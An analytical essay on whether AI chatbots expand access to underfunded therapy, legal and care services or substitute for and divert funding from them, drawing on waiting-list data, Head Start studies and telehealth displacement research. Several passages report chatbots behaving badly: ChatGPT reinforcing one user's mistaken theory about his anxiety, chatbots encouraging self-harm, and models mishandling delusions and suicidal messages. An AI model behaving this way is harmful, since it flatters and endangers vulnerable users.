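# When AI Fills Gaps in Underfunded Human Services: Added Access or Substitution?

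## Scarce human services and the AI now filling in for them

Therapy, legal advice and elder care consist mostly of another person's time, and governments and charities pay for less of that time than people need. People now use AI chatbots, which are available at any hour and often free, for emotional support, legal information and company. Some of these users had no access to human help. Others give up a therapist or lawyer they could have had, or lose one later because a funder decides the software is good enough. The same chatbot can have all of these effects, so whether it adds to human help or replaces it is largely an empirical question that depends on the service and setting.

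Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and already used AI chatbots for support. One, a 62-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, learned during a family conflict that professional help might be four months away or more. She wanted "some support right then from some person" but had nobody to talk to, so she turned to ChatGPT, which would respond even at 2am.

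Even her case, which looks easy, counts as a gain only if several things are true. It has to be true that no friend, family doctor or helpline would have stepped in without ChatGPT. The conversations have to leave her better off than she would have been without them. If she still needs an appointment when her turn comes, the clinic has to have one to give and she has to take it. Whether the clinic has one depends on funders, who may pay for less care if people on the waiting list seem to be coping. She can judge roughly whether the chats help her, but she can't see how they affect the clinic's budget.

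### The size of the gap, and how services ration help

At the end of July 2026, 1,415,045 people in England were waiting for assessment, treatment or support, according to NHS England's *Mental Health, Learning Disability and Autism Overview Statistics, Quarter 1 2026-27*. This count overstates the number waiting for therapy because it includes assessments for autism and dementia, gender identity services and addiction treatment. But it leaves out people who have already dropped off a waiting list. *Using AI for emotional support* (2026), guidance from the British helpline charity Samaritans, reports that more than half a million people referred for NHS talking therapies in 2025 never reached the front of the queue.

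The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1974, is the largest funder of civil legal aid in the United States. The organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, about 1.8 million a year.

Waiting lists are a less reliable guide to the shortage in older people's care, because the price deters some people from seeking it. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Failing us all*, a briefing from September 2026, describes England's charging system for social care as unfair, expensive to use and little protection for people who are economically insecure. Older people who decide to manage without a carer because of the likely bill never join a waiting list, so nobody counts them.

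Queues, eligibility rules and prices limit access in different ways. In July, 75,739 children and young people in England had been waiting more than 104 weeks for community mental health services. Most mental health services there have no robust, mandatory standard for access, as Andy Bell notes in the Centre for Mental Health's *What the new mental health, learning disability and autism dashboard tells us* (2026), so waiting lists can often grow without anyone breaking a rule. In its announcement of this year's budget request, LSC (2026) gives the income limit for eligibility as $19,950 for a single person and $41,250 for a family of four. Someone living alone on $20,500 is therefore ineligible, and isn't counted among the 1.8 million either. Price is also a barrier, and a writer in The Independent puts private therapy in Britain at upwards of £60 an hour.

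Services also ration by limiting how much help they give. Of the people legal aid organisations help with LSC money, 29% get full representation. The rest get advice or brief service.

These differences matter for judging AI because they affect what a user could lose by relying on it. A chatbot might lead someone in a queue to give up her place and miss the human help she would have received, a risk that doesn't apply to someone whose income is too high to qualify.

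### Substitution, expansion and diversion

*Substitution* means that a person uses the AI service in place of human help they would otherwise have received. *Expansion* means that the AI service helps a person who would otherwise have received no help. Both terms apply to individuals and depend on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody observes directly. The 62-year-old woman is probably a case of expansion, at least for the months of her wait. A 31-year-old woman in the same study is harder to classify. She told Purohit and Heuer that she could either pay and wait about two weeks or wait a lot longer on the NHS list. ChatGPT replaced a therapist in her case if she would otherwise have paid to see one.

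*Diversion* means that a human service loses money, staff posts or political support because an AI service exists.

Substitution can occur without diversion. For example, a hypothetical clinic has 100 therapy places a year, and 150 people ask for one. Without AI, 100 people get therapy and 50 get nothing. When the clinic's patients can use a chatbot, 20 of the 100 choose it over therapy, which is substitution. The clinic keeps its budget and gives the 20 freed places to people who would otherwise have missed out. The remaining 30 use the chatbot, which is expansion. In total, 100 people get therapy and 50 use the chatbot.

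Suppose instead that the funder takes the 20 free places as a sign of falling demand and stops paying for them. The year then ends with 80 people in therapy and 70 on the chatbot, and diversion has occurred. The count of people served, the number a vendor or ministry is most likely to publish, is 150 in both cases.

Under this definition, a funding cut counts as diversion only if the availability of AI influenced the decision. The White House budget proposal for 2027 would end LSC's grants and leave $21 million to close the organisation down. If that happened while more tenants were asking chatbots about eviction, it would look like diversion, but LSC's account of the proposal does not mention AI.

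### What the disagreement is about

The usual defence of chatbots in this setting is that imperfect help is better than none. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey researcher's view that AI may help make up for a shortage of clinicians as the problem grows, provided its advice is sound. *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, Gilbert's discussion paper for the Centre for Mental Health, cites researchers who make the same case for people who are waiting for therapy, can't afford it or don't need intensive treatment.

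The case for AI is strongest where human help is scarcest. Low-income regions have on average one mental health professional per 100,000 people, compared with 60 in high-income countries, according to figures that Purohit and Heuer cite. No training programme will close that gap in time for the people now in distress, and a chatbot there has very little human service to displace. Rich countries also have shortages. *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that 137 million Americans lived in officially designated shortage areas in December 2025. Withholding an AI tool from these people because a therapist would be better ignores the fact that many of them were never going to get a therapist. Human therapy is also imperfect. In the latest month of data from NHS England, 46.9% of referrals to its talking therapies ended in what the service classes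 as reliable recovery.

The argument that some help is better than none depends mostly on the chatbot's advice being sound. Samaritans warns that chatbots sometimes give harmful advice and encourage self-harm or suicide, and people have died after following it. A bad enough conversation is worse than none. People without a therapist may also have other support, such as a sister or a helpline, so the alternative to a chatbot isn't necessarily no help at all.

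Many practitioners would accept AI only as a supplement to human care. Cohen, the therapist who wrote in Psychiatric Times, tells clients to treat a chatbot as one tool alongside face-to-face therapy, useful for organising their thoughts before a session or rehearsing a difficult conversation. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners in which 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight. The poll measured practitioners' concerns rather than harm to patients. People who have lived with mental illness often make a similar distinction between supplementing and replacing human care. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

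The best argument for this view is probably Gilbert's own experience. While coming off an anti-anxiety medicine, he asked ChatGPT whether his symptoms could be withdrawal. The answers were useful, and he kept asking questions over some weeks. Then he offered his own theory that his eye movements were the root of his anxiety, and ChatGPT discussed it at length and reinforced it. Gilbert grew uneasy and sent an account of the exchange to his therapist, who told him to stop at once. The therapist knew that Gilbert was prone to excessive introspection, and was willing to tell him something unwelcome. The episode fits Cohen's theory that the discomfort of being contradicted is part of how therapy works, since a system built to be agreeable removes that discomfort.

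Cohen goes too far in treating the ability to challenge people as uniquely human. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees, worried about work, recalled ChatGPT asking whether he had spoken to anyone else and whether he could raise the problem with his manager. Those questions challenged him mildly, and developers can train models to challenge people more. The bigger problem is that "supplement, never replace" doesn't help the woman with the four-month wait, who has no therapy to supplement. A strict reading of the rule would bar her from using AI, while a looser one would allow it as "better than nothing," with a warning.

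Others think the debate over chatbots should start with the conditions that lead people to use them. In *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, Harroe (2026), chief executive of the British suicide-prevention charity Harmless, argues that when a chatbot is someone's most accessible confidant, "the failure does not begin with the code" but with loneliness, poverty and the lack of human support. On this view, AI hides a failure to fund and organise help and shifts responsibility onto individuals and companies. Gilbert fears that self-care with AI may become a "demand management tool" that keeps marginalised people away from services. Purohit and Heuer found users protecting their own privacy and enforcing their own limits, work that a clinic would normally share. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that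 reliance on general-purpose chatbots displaces labour and concentrates economic power in the firms that run them.

This argument has force because waiting lists are visible. Officials publish their length, and charities quote it to ministers. Someone who talks to ChatGPT at 2am isn't counted in those statistics, and Gilbert points out that such use is largely invisible to health systems. If enough people stop asking for appointments, the evidence of their need will disappear even though the need remains. The company that owns a chatbot can also withdraw it, as happened when Woebot, one of the best-studied therapy chatbots, left the consumer market in 2025.

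This argument has two problems. The shortage came before the chatbots, and removing them would not pay for more therapists. (Harroe doesn't propose removing them; she wants tough regulation as well as human support.) Money may also be only part of what services lack. IPPR's *Time to act*, a think-tank report from November 2026, notes that spending and staffing in England's mental health services have grown over the past decade, and warns that extra resources could disappear into the same cycle of assessment, referral and return. Gilbert writes that demand management by AI "seems to be happening in the US", but his evidence is a poll in which uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to rely on AI for mental health advice. This indicates which people are short of care, but doesn't show that anyone diverted funding.

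To some extent these camps are answering different questions. The case for imperfect help is about whether one person is better off tonight with a chatbot or without it, while the case about hidden failure is about what the clinic will look like in five years. Both can be right about the same product, and then the decision depends on how much of its use expands access and how much diversion from human services follows.

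### Four kinds of service

The answer also depends on the kind of service. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to compose a new reply to each message. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish these systems from specialised agents such as customer-service bots. Developers did not design general chatbots primarily for mental health, and these chatbots may fall outside medical regulation.

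Some chatbots are built specifically for therapy. Woebot and Wysa, for instance, draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Older therapy chatbots followed scripts or picked from a fixed set of replies, which made them less prone to error but also repetitive and narrow, according to Purohit and Heuer. Many current ones use a language model constrained by scripted content and safety checks, so they are becoming harder to distinguish from general chatbots.

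A digital therapeutic is software that delivers a structured treatment, such as a course of exercises for depression, with or without a human guide. A therapy chatbot that takes users through a set programme is one example, but a digital therapeutic does not have to converse. Telehealth is care from a human clinician by video, phone or text.

Only telehealth uses staff time for every contact. A therapist who sees six patients a day in person can see about six a day by video, though the patients no longer have to travel. In a guided digital therapeutic, a coach might spend a few minutes a week on someone who uses the program daily. A chatbot can answer each new message without staff time, although people still have to build and oversee the system. Telehealth can therefore bring in new patients, but it cannot run without clinicians. Software that replies by itself can reach far more people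 per member of staff, which is why it appeals both to people facing a waiting list and to those looking to cut jobs.

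## Setting the comparison: what people would have had without the AI

A chatbot that slightly eases anxiety is a gain for someone who would otherwise have had no help, but a loss for someone who would have seen a therapist. Anyone judging the chatbot therefore has to choose a comparator, the alternative they measure it against.

How much a chatbot helps depends on what the person would have had without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a course of therapy gives a patient 1 unit of benefit and a few months with a chatbot gives 0.3, both relative to no help at all. The chatbot adds 0.3 for someone with no prospect of therapy, but someone who could start therapy this week and picks the chatbot instead loses 0.7.

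A later appointment is harder to score because the result depends on whether the patient takes it. Say therapy after a four-month wait is worth only 0.8 because she has had four bad months. If she uses the chatbot while she waits and then takes the appointment, she is 0.3 better off. If the chatbot makes her feel well enough to give up her place, she ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.8. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), the Academy's president, Laurie Patton, writes that AI tools can provide "a bridge when underfunded systems might falter," which describes only the case where the patient goes on to therapy.

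Research on therapy chatbots also gives different impressions depending on what the chatbot is compared with. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a language model that researchers had trained on mental health dialogues, users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared other language models with human therapists, using ten messages they had written to indicate problems such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and every model did significantly worse. The gap may be different for today's models, which are much more capable, and in actual treatment, which involves more than answering ten messages. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can be better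 than a waiting list and worse than a therapist.

Companies can blur the comparison in their marketing. Woebot's website called the chatbot an "ally" rather than a therapist, but it also advertised the absence of appointments and waiting rooms. *Waiting for a digital therapist* points out that this invites comparison with a visit to a therapist rather than with a self-help book. *The Irreducible Link*, a review in La Vie des idées of Allison Pugh's book *The Last Human Job*, lists three arguments that Pugh finds people making for AI, which are that it is better than nothing, that it is better than humans, and that AI and humans are better together. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a trial that compares AI with a waiting list supports only the first.

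### What preschools show about comparators

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from Head Start, the free American preschool programme for poor children. In 2002 researchers used a lottery to assign places among more than 4,000 applicants. Children who won a place did somewhat better on tests in the first year, but the gains soon faded, and many commentators concluded that the programme didn't work.

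Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reanalyzed the data to find where children who lost the lottery had gone. Winning a place cut the share of children at other preschools from 31.5% to 8.3%, and the share at home from 55% to 9.5%. Head Start's displacement share, meaning the share of children drawn in by the lottery who would have been in preschool anyway, was therefore 34%.

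Kline and Walters then estimated the effect for each group. Children who would otherwise have stayed at home gained about 0.35 standard deviations on the tests, a sizeable effect, while those who would have gone to another preschool gained roughly nothing. These estimates rely on a statistical model of how parents choose care. Another team, using a different method and only one of the tests, found the same pattern but put the gain over home care at 0.21 standard deviations. Part of the dispute over whether Head Start works was about what the children would have done without it.

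### Adding up the gains and losses

We can use the same reasoning to assess an AI service. Let N be the number of people who use it in a year, and b_A the average benefit to each, net of any harm and relative to no help at all. The total benefit to users is N·b_A. A vendor would probably prefer to report only this total.

Some of those users would otherwise have had human help. If the displacement share is s, they leave s·N human places free. A clinic may give those places to other people in need, and the reuse share, r, is the fraction for which this happens. The remaining s·N·(1 − r) places disappear. A funder may also decide that, with the AI available, it can cut C further courses of human help that nobody had given up. Adding these together:

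Human courses lost = s·N·(1 − r) + C

If each course of human help is worth b_H, then:

Net benefit = N·b_A − s·N·(1 − r)·b_H − C·b_H

When a patient gives up a place in human care and someone else takes it, the place doesn't count as a loss, because the newcomer gains what the patient gave up. In an example with invented numbers, the AI service has 10,000 users, 45% of whom would otherwise have had human help. A course of human help is worth 1 and the AI is worth 0.3.

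| Share of freed places refilled (r) | Further courses cut (C) | Human courses lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +3,000 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4,500 | −1,500 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

In every row, 4,500 people leave human care for the chatbot. This does little damage if the clinic refills their places, but a lot if the funder cuts them. A survey finding that nearly half of a chatbot's users had given up therapy would not be enough to show which row applied. In the last row, the clinic refills every freed place, but cuts elsewhere cancel the whole gain. *To chat or bot to chat*, a paper on the ethics of mental health chatbots, warns of both substitution and diversion.

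When C is zero, the service breaks even at r = 1 − b_A/(s·b_H). If s is below b_A/b_H (0.3 in this example), the total is positive even if every freed place disappears. In a region with almost no therapists, s is close to zero, so the total depends mainly on whether the chatbot helps. Researchers have measured s for telehealth, while r and C depend on what managers and funders do afterwards.

Displacement is easy to count twice. In the formula, b_A must compare the AI with no help. If a trial's control group included people seeing therapists, its result already reflects some of the loss from displacement, and subtracting s·N·(1 − r)·b_H would count that loss again. The overall first-year gain from attending Head Start, 0.247 standard deviations, comes from a mixed comparison of this kind.

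The formula also leaves out the money that a funder saves by closing places. Kline and Walters estimate that a dollar spent on expanding Head Start yields $1.10 in children's after-tax lifetime earnings without counting savings at other preschools, and $1.84 if those preschools shrink and the government keeps the savings. But closing places did little harm in that case because Head Start was about as good as the preschools it drew from. If a chatbot is worth a third as much as a therapist, the savings have to pay for other benefits to make up the difference. In the third row of the table, they would have to pay for another 1,500 units of benefit to break even.

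### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula assumes that whoever takes a freed place benefits as much as the person who left it. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes the hope among supporters of AI that chatbots will handle milder cases and free professionals to see other patients. If the newcomers are sicker and gain 1.2 units each, the +3,000 in the first row becomes +3,900. If they gain only half a unit, perhaps because they need more than the clinic offers, the figure falls to +750.

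The preschool evidence is encouraging on this point. Kline and Walters call seats at oversubscribed competitors "rationed substitutes," because when a child leaves one for Head Start, another can take it. A dollar spent on Head Start returns $1.10 if the children who fill those seats gain nothing, and $2.19 if they gain as much as the model estimates. That estimate is shaky because the lottery assigned Head Start places, not the vacated seats. *Treatment Effects with Targeting Instruments* (2020) shows formally that the standard model of the experiment rules out children who move from home into a vacated seat, although the cost-benefit result depends heavily on their gain. A trial that gives a chatbot to a random half of patients will miss the same kind of gain unless someone also tracks who gets the appointments those patients give up.

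Averaging is a more serious problem, because it can hide harm to a minority of users. If 9,500 users gain 0.4 each and 500 lose 1.6 each, b_A is still 0.3. The 500 could well be the most severely ill. Moore and colleagues found that the models handled messages suggesting mania almost perfectly, but two of the best models responded appropriately to messages suggesting delusions only about 45% of the time. When a user wrote as though he were already dead, none of the language models told him he was alive. The Therabot trial doesn't show how such people fare, because the researchers screened out anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent. An evaluator should calculate the benefit separately for people with severe illness, but would still have to judge whether mild relief for thousands makes up for serious harm to a few hundred.

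Some effects also take years to appear, so a study that stops after three years can miss most of the benefit. By the third year, the test-score advantage from winning a Head Start place had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. But in a Tennessee experiment that Kline and Walters discuss, kindergarten classes that raised test scores also raised earnings at age 27, even though the score gains had faded.

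With chatbots, the error could go in the other direction if users feel better for a month but cope worse later. In 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences reported that no study had examined whether improvements from language models last, or what happens when people stop using them. In the same volume, the sociologist and psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that therapists try to build resilience and a capacity for relationships, and don't necessarily aim to send a patient home happier. If Turkle is right, short-term mood scores could miss much of therapy's benefit and make b_H look too close to b_A. But Turkle gives no measurements, and plenty of therapy may not achieve this.

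Finally, the service used for comparison can get worse. Suppose the funder closes all 4,500 places that users gave up in the first year. The next year another 10,000 people use the chatbot, and none of them could have had therapy because so many places are gone. An evaluator who compares them with the current clinic will find no displacement and report a gain of 3,000. But without the chatbot those 4,500 places would still exist, so the result is again a loss of 1,500. The right comparison is with the service that would have existed without the AI, which may be better or worse than today's. The closed places therefore belong in C for as long as they would otherwise have stayed open, and cuts that the funder would have made anyway still don't count against the chatbot.

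### Whether to accept a baseline that underfunding produced

That last rule can seem too lenient. If a government severely underfunds a service for reasons unrelated to AI, a chatbot will look better by comparison as the service gets worse. Medical ethicists have argued over a similar problem for years.

Persad and Emanuel (2016), in *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments*, defend giving more people second-best care. Their main example is HIV treatment, which cost about $60 a year with stavudine, an older drug with serious side effects, and $150 with the safer tenofovir. The money that treated two people with tenofovir could treat five with stavudine, at a time when at least 20 million of the 35 million people with HIV had no treatment. Persad and Emanuel argue that using the cheaper drug does more good per dollar, narrows the gap between treated and untreated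 people, and gives priority to those who are worst off. In *The Case for Resource Sensitivity*, Persad and Emanuel (2017) argue that a doctor can ethically screen for cervical cancer with laboratory tests in Chicago and with the simpler method of acetic acid and the naked eye in Botswana.

They also answer the objection that the world has enough money to give everyone the best drug. They agree that it does, but until someone can plausibly find that money, insisting on the best drug leaves millions untreated. Withholding the cheaper drug to push companies to lower prices would be manipulative, because the patients never agreed to be used as leverage. This is also a good argument against keeping chatbots from people on waiting lists to keep up pressure for more therapists.

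Persad and Emanuel argue that funders shouldn't favour people who already receive care, and may move money away from them to meet greater needs elsewhere. That could justify closing therapy places to pay for chatbots, provided total benefit increased and the worst off gained, though many supporters of chatbots might not want to go that far.

But the comparison with drugs is limited. Stavudine was known to suppress the virus, and Persad and Emanuel defend only effective treatments. For many chatbots, b_A is uncertain, particularly for the sickest users. A chatbot may also differ from therapy in kind. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, argues that these systems simulate a therapeutic relationship but can't meet its ethical requirements. Ghosh and colleagues add that chatbots leave a gap in accountability when they substitute for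 care. People in a second tier served by chatbots could have a worse service with no one accountable for it.

In *Denaturalizing scarcity*, Schrecker (2008) challenges the starting point of this comparison, arguing that most shortages in health care result from decisions and that ethicists who simply accept them end up debating how to share out what is left. The United States, for example, then left more than 40 million people without health insurance. One estimate put the cost of covering them at $100 billion a year, half of what the country was spending annually on the war in Iraq. Turkle responds similarly to the claim that "there are no people for these jobs," arguing that the money going into AI for mental health could train a great many therapists. That may be true of society as a whole, but most of the money belongs to private investors, and a clinic manager can't redirect it.

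Accepting the shortage for now can also make it permanent. *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, a global health practitioner's reply to Persad and Emanuel, grants that their approach suits some places and times but warns that, as conditions change, settling for a good option may get in the way of a better one. *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* argues that AI could be "decidedly better than no services at all" where services are scarce, but is no substitute for the many layers of care in a rich country's health system. However, many people in rich countries can't get any of that care.

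Moore and colleagues think the risks outweigh the argument from scarcity, and suggest using language models to help people sign up for insurance, file claims and find a therapist with space. That would help Americans who are struggling with the paperwork, but it would do much less for someone on a waiting list because every therapist is full.

*Should Priority Setting Also Be Concerned About Profound Socio-Economic Transformations?* suggests that researchers divide the work, with some contesting the causes of scarcity and others making the best use of existing resources. For judging an AI service, though, it matters more who is making the comparison. The woman with the four-month wait didn't set the clinic's budget, and if she has no other help, "better than nothing" accurately describes her choice. The same is true of a small charity that can't afford therapists. A health ministry has a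 weaker justification for saying this because it helped decide that no other help would be available. It ought to compare the chatbot with the human help that the same money would buy.

Human therapy won't always come out ahead on this test. If a chatbot costs £10 a user and a course of therapy costs £500 (also invented figures), the money for 10,000 chatbot users would buy 200 courses. If the ministry keeps the freed places open, the chatbot produces 3,000 units of benefit, far more than the 200 units from therapy. If it closes them, the chatbot produces a loss of 1,500 units, and the money would be better spent on therapy.

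## Estimating how much use is new: the evidence from telehealth

Economists have been estimating the displacement share for telehealth for about a decade, mainly because insurers wanted to know what it would cost to cover. An insurer pays for one appointment either way if a video appointment replaces a clinic visit, but it pays for an extra one if the patient would otherwise have stayed at home. Whether video appointments replace visits or add to them is the first question about telehealth that BenefitsPRO (2024) lists from Michael Cohen, an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The American Hospital Association's *Telehealth* quotes the CBO, which estimates what bills before Congress would cost, as reasoning that covering telehealth might well raise spending if patients "would otherwise not have received care." The new use that raises spending in this way is also the added access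 that supporters of wider access want.

The results vary widely. One Swedish study found no evidence of substitution, a Californian study put the displacement share at 12%, and an American industry report put it at 74%. The estimates differ partly because the services differ and partly because researchers made the comparison in different ways.

### Matching users with non-users

An influential early estimate comes from Ashwood and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-to-consumer telehealth may increase access to care but does not decrease spending*. They used insurance claims from about 300,000 members of CalPERS, which arranges health cover for California's public employees. They matched patients who used a telehealth company for acute respiratory infections with similar patients who didn't, and compared how each group's use of care changed. They estimated that only 12% of the telehealth visits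 replaced a visit to another provider and the other 88% were new.

Matching telehealth users with similar non-users can understate how many clinic visits telehealth replaces, because people use telehealth when they have just fallen ill. Researchers can match on age, sex and past illnesses, but past records don't show who has just developed a sore throat. Suppose 100 people call a doctor through an app and make 15 clinic visits that month, and that without the app they would have made 60. The calls replaced 45 visits. But if a researcher compares these people with 100 similar people who stayed healthy and made 20 visits, the calls will appear to have replaced only 5.

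Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson (2021) make this criticism of the Californian study in *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away*. They also apply it to earlier Swedish work by two of them, which had found no substitution.

Researchers who ask patients get much higher figures. In American surveys, more than 45% of telehealth users say the call replaced a visit. Ellegård and colleagues suspect this figure is too high, because patients may want to justify having sought care.

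### Comparing doctors instead of patients

Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine*, avoided the problem by comparing patients according to how much their doctors used telemedicine. During Israel's first lockdown, in spring 2020, some family doctors moved far more of their appointments to phone and video than others did, and the difference persisted after the country reopened in May. Patients of the half of doctors who used telemedicine more then had 30% of their primary care visits remotely, compared with 8% for other patients. Patients were grouped by the doctor they had the year before, so falling ill in May could not affect which group they were in, and the two groups should have been about equally ill.

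Zeltzer and colleagues used data on 12 million episodes of care at Israel's largest health provider. They compared how each group changed from before the lockdown to after it, a method economists call difference-in-differences. This removes fixed differences between the groups, provided that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Patients of the doctors who were keener on telehealth used 3.5% more primary care, but their care in the 30 days after a first visit cost 5% less, so total costs fell slightly.

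These figures imply a high displacement share. For every 100 visits by patients of the less keen doctors, 8 were remote. Patients of the keener doctors made about 103.5 visits, of which 31 were remote. That is 23 more remote visits but only 3.5 more visits in total, so roughly 85% of the extra remote visits replaced visits in person. (The calculation is rough because it treats the two groups as identical before the lockdown.)

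The main results cover only two months, when many patients may have been catching up on care they had put off. But Zeltzer and colleagues found similar results for illnesses that need prompt care, and again in 2021 after Israel's vaccination campaign. A bigger limitation is that the doctors were salaried and gained nothing by adding appointments. Zeltzer and colleagues warn that it may be harder to get the right mix of remote and in-person care where insurers pay for each visit.

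### What happened when Swedes turned 20

The 2021 paper by Ellegård and colleagues has the cleverest design. The Economic Journal published a revised version in January 2026. A 2015 Swedish law let patients seek care outside their home region. Companies then set up in one region, treated patients nationwide through a phone app, and billed each patient's home region per consultation. By 2018 these companies handled about a fifth of primary care doctors' consultations with young adults.

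The apps were free until a patient's 20th birthday, after which a consultation cost about €25. Hardly anyone's health changes on that day. If the fee leads some patients to visit a clinic instead of using the app, the number who switch shows how many online consultations had been replacing clinic visits.

Other things also change at 20. In Västra Götaland, one of the two regions in the study, clinics start charging at the same age, and before the apps existed, young people's clinic visits dropped at that birthday. Ellegård and colleagues therefore subtracted the drop among people who had turned 20 before mid-2016, when the apps took off. Among those who turned 20 in 2018, the drop had almost disappeared. The rise in clinic visits reported in summaries of the study is therefore relative to the drop that would normally have occurred.

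Comparing the 120 days on each side of the birthday, Ellegård and colleagues found that online consultations fell by 0.149 per person per year, about half. Clinic visits rose by 0.067, relative to the older group. The displacement share is the ratio of the two:

s = 0.067 / 0.149 = 0.45

For every 1,000 people, the fee reduced online consultations by 149 a year and increased visits to clinic doctors by 67. Patients did not replace the other 82 consultations with visits to a doctor.

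Several checks support the result. In Stockholm, clinics start charging at 18, so no other fees change at 20, and a simple before-and-after comparison there gives 48%. Nothing similar happens at the 19th or 21st birthday. Leaving out the four weeks on each side of the 20th birthday makes little difference, so the result doesn't come from people rushing to use the app while it was free.

But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 84%. That range includes both the Californian figure of 12% and the highest American figure of 74%. The results for particular groups are even less precise.

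| Group or type of visit | Share of online consultations that replaced a visit | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, visits to clinic doctors | 45% | 6% to 84% |
| Men | 103% | −5% to 210% |
| Women | 26% | −12% to 64% |
| Respiratory infections | 159% | 51% to 267% |
| Skin conditions | 4% | −47% to 55% |
| Genital and reproductive health | −8% | −75% to 58% |
| Everyone, visits to doctors, nurses and midwives | 63% | 1% to 126% |

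A share above 100% would mean that each online consultation replaced more than one visit, and a negative share would mean that online consultations led to extra visits. The low figures for skin conditions and reproductive health make sense. Many people wouldn't travel to a clinic about a rash, and a nurse on the clinic's phone line might tell them not to. Midwives usually handle contraception in Sweden, so the app had few doctors' visits to replace.

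The Californian study's estimate for the same kind of illness was 12%, and even the lower end of the Swedish interval for respiratory infections is about four times as high. The gap must come from the method or the health system rather than the illness, and Ellegård and colleagues' criticism of matching is a plausible explanation for much of it.

The Swedish design measures only the consultations that a €25 fee deters. If the people who kept paying were sicker, more of their consultations may have replaced clinic visits, and 45% would be too low an estimate of the share replaced among all users.

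### Whether the new consultations were worth having

Ellegård and colleagues also found that nearly half of the extra consultations were single encounters with no follow-up within 14 days, which fits the idea that convenience leads people to ask about milder problems. Only about 8% were an extra step before a visit the patient had to make anyway.

Mild problems can be worth a doctor's time. In the University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors*, Kjellsson notes that people can't easily tell which problems need care without seeing someone medically trained, and that "easing people's worries also has a value." Young men, who tend to avoid doctors, also made more visits to youth clinics, possibly because an online doctor had sent them there. According to Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026), the published version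 found no increase in unnecessary prescriptions or complications, though its estimates for rare events were imprecise.

The displacement share also determines whether the apps save money. If 100 online consultations replace 45 clinic visits, they break even when each costs 45% as much as a visit. Ellegård and colleagues put the cost at 36% in their main estimate and between 42% and 52% under more cautious assumptions, so the extra care added roughly nothing to the cost of producing care. It still cost taxpayers money, because the regions paid the companies about twice what the doctors' time cost. To the extent that this money came from a fixed health budget, it left less for patients whose problems an app can't treat.

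### The American figure of 74%

In 2020 Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for older people, temporarily began paying for much more telehealth. The expanded coverage expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it, so both supporters and opponents of an extension want to know how much telehealth use is new.

The highest estimate comes from an organisation with a stake in the answer. Baker (2025), in *Multi-System Analysis*, a document for the American Telemedicine Association, reports that 74% of virtual visits by Medicare patients at a group of large health systems replaced other care. Baker's formula is:

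s = 1 − (change in total visits ÷ virtual visits added)

The formula uses the change in visits from 2019 to 2023 with no comparison group, so it counts any drop from other causes as displacement by telehealth. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 visits in 2019 and 1,050 in 2023, including 200 new virtual ones. The formula gives a displacement share of 75%. But if the pandemic would have cut visits to 900 without telehealth, then telehealth added 150 visits and the displacement share is only 25%.

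Lum, Sadej and colleagues (2024) report in *Telehealth Access and Substitution in the VHA* that scheduled mental health visits for American veterans fell from 2.26 million in the second quarter of 2019 to 1.89 million in the same quarter of 2022, while the remote share rose from 3% to 64%. Baker's formula would give a displacement share of 132%. Unless video appointments made veterans need fewer appointments overall, much of the fall in visits had another cause.

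Baker's results for individual health systems range from 30% to 320%. Baker says some figures exceed 100% because one virtual consultation with a specialist can replace several visits and a transfer to a distant hospital. That probably happens in rural areas, but the formula would also produce such figures wherever visits fell for unrelated reasons. The 74% has a margin of error of plus or minus six points, which is hard to reconcile with Baker's estimate that the change in total visits per person was somewhere between a fall of 0.57 and a rise of 1.19. Baker even describes one company's increase from 1.76 to 2.25 visits per patient as a substitutive pattern.

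Baker contrasts the 74% with a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumption of 30% to 50%. The American Telemedicine Association's press release for the same analysis, *Nine Health Systems Show Telehealth Replaces, Not Adds, Medicare Visits*, gives the CBO's assumption as 30%. Baker cites no CBO document for the range, and the CBO's own statements suggest that it judges each proposal separately. In a 2015 explanation of its method, which the Benton Institute's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine* reproduces, the CBO treats it as an open question whether telehealth would replace other services or add to them, and says it consults cost data and academic research. In *H.R. 3727 Increasing Telehealth Access in Medicare Act* (2017), the CBO estimated that a bill to help private Medicare plans offer telehealth would reduce federal spending by only $4 million over ten years.

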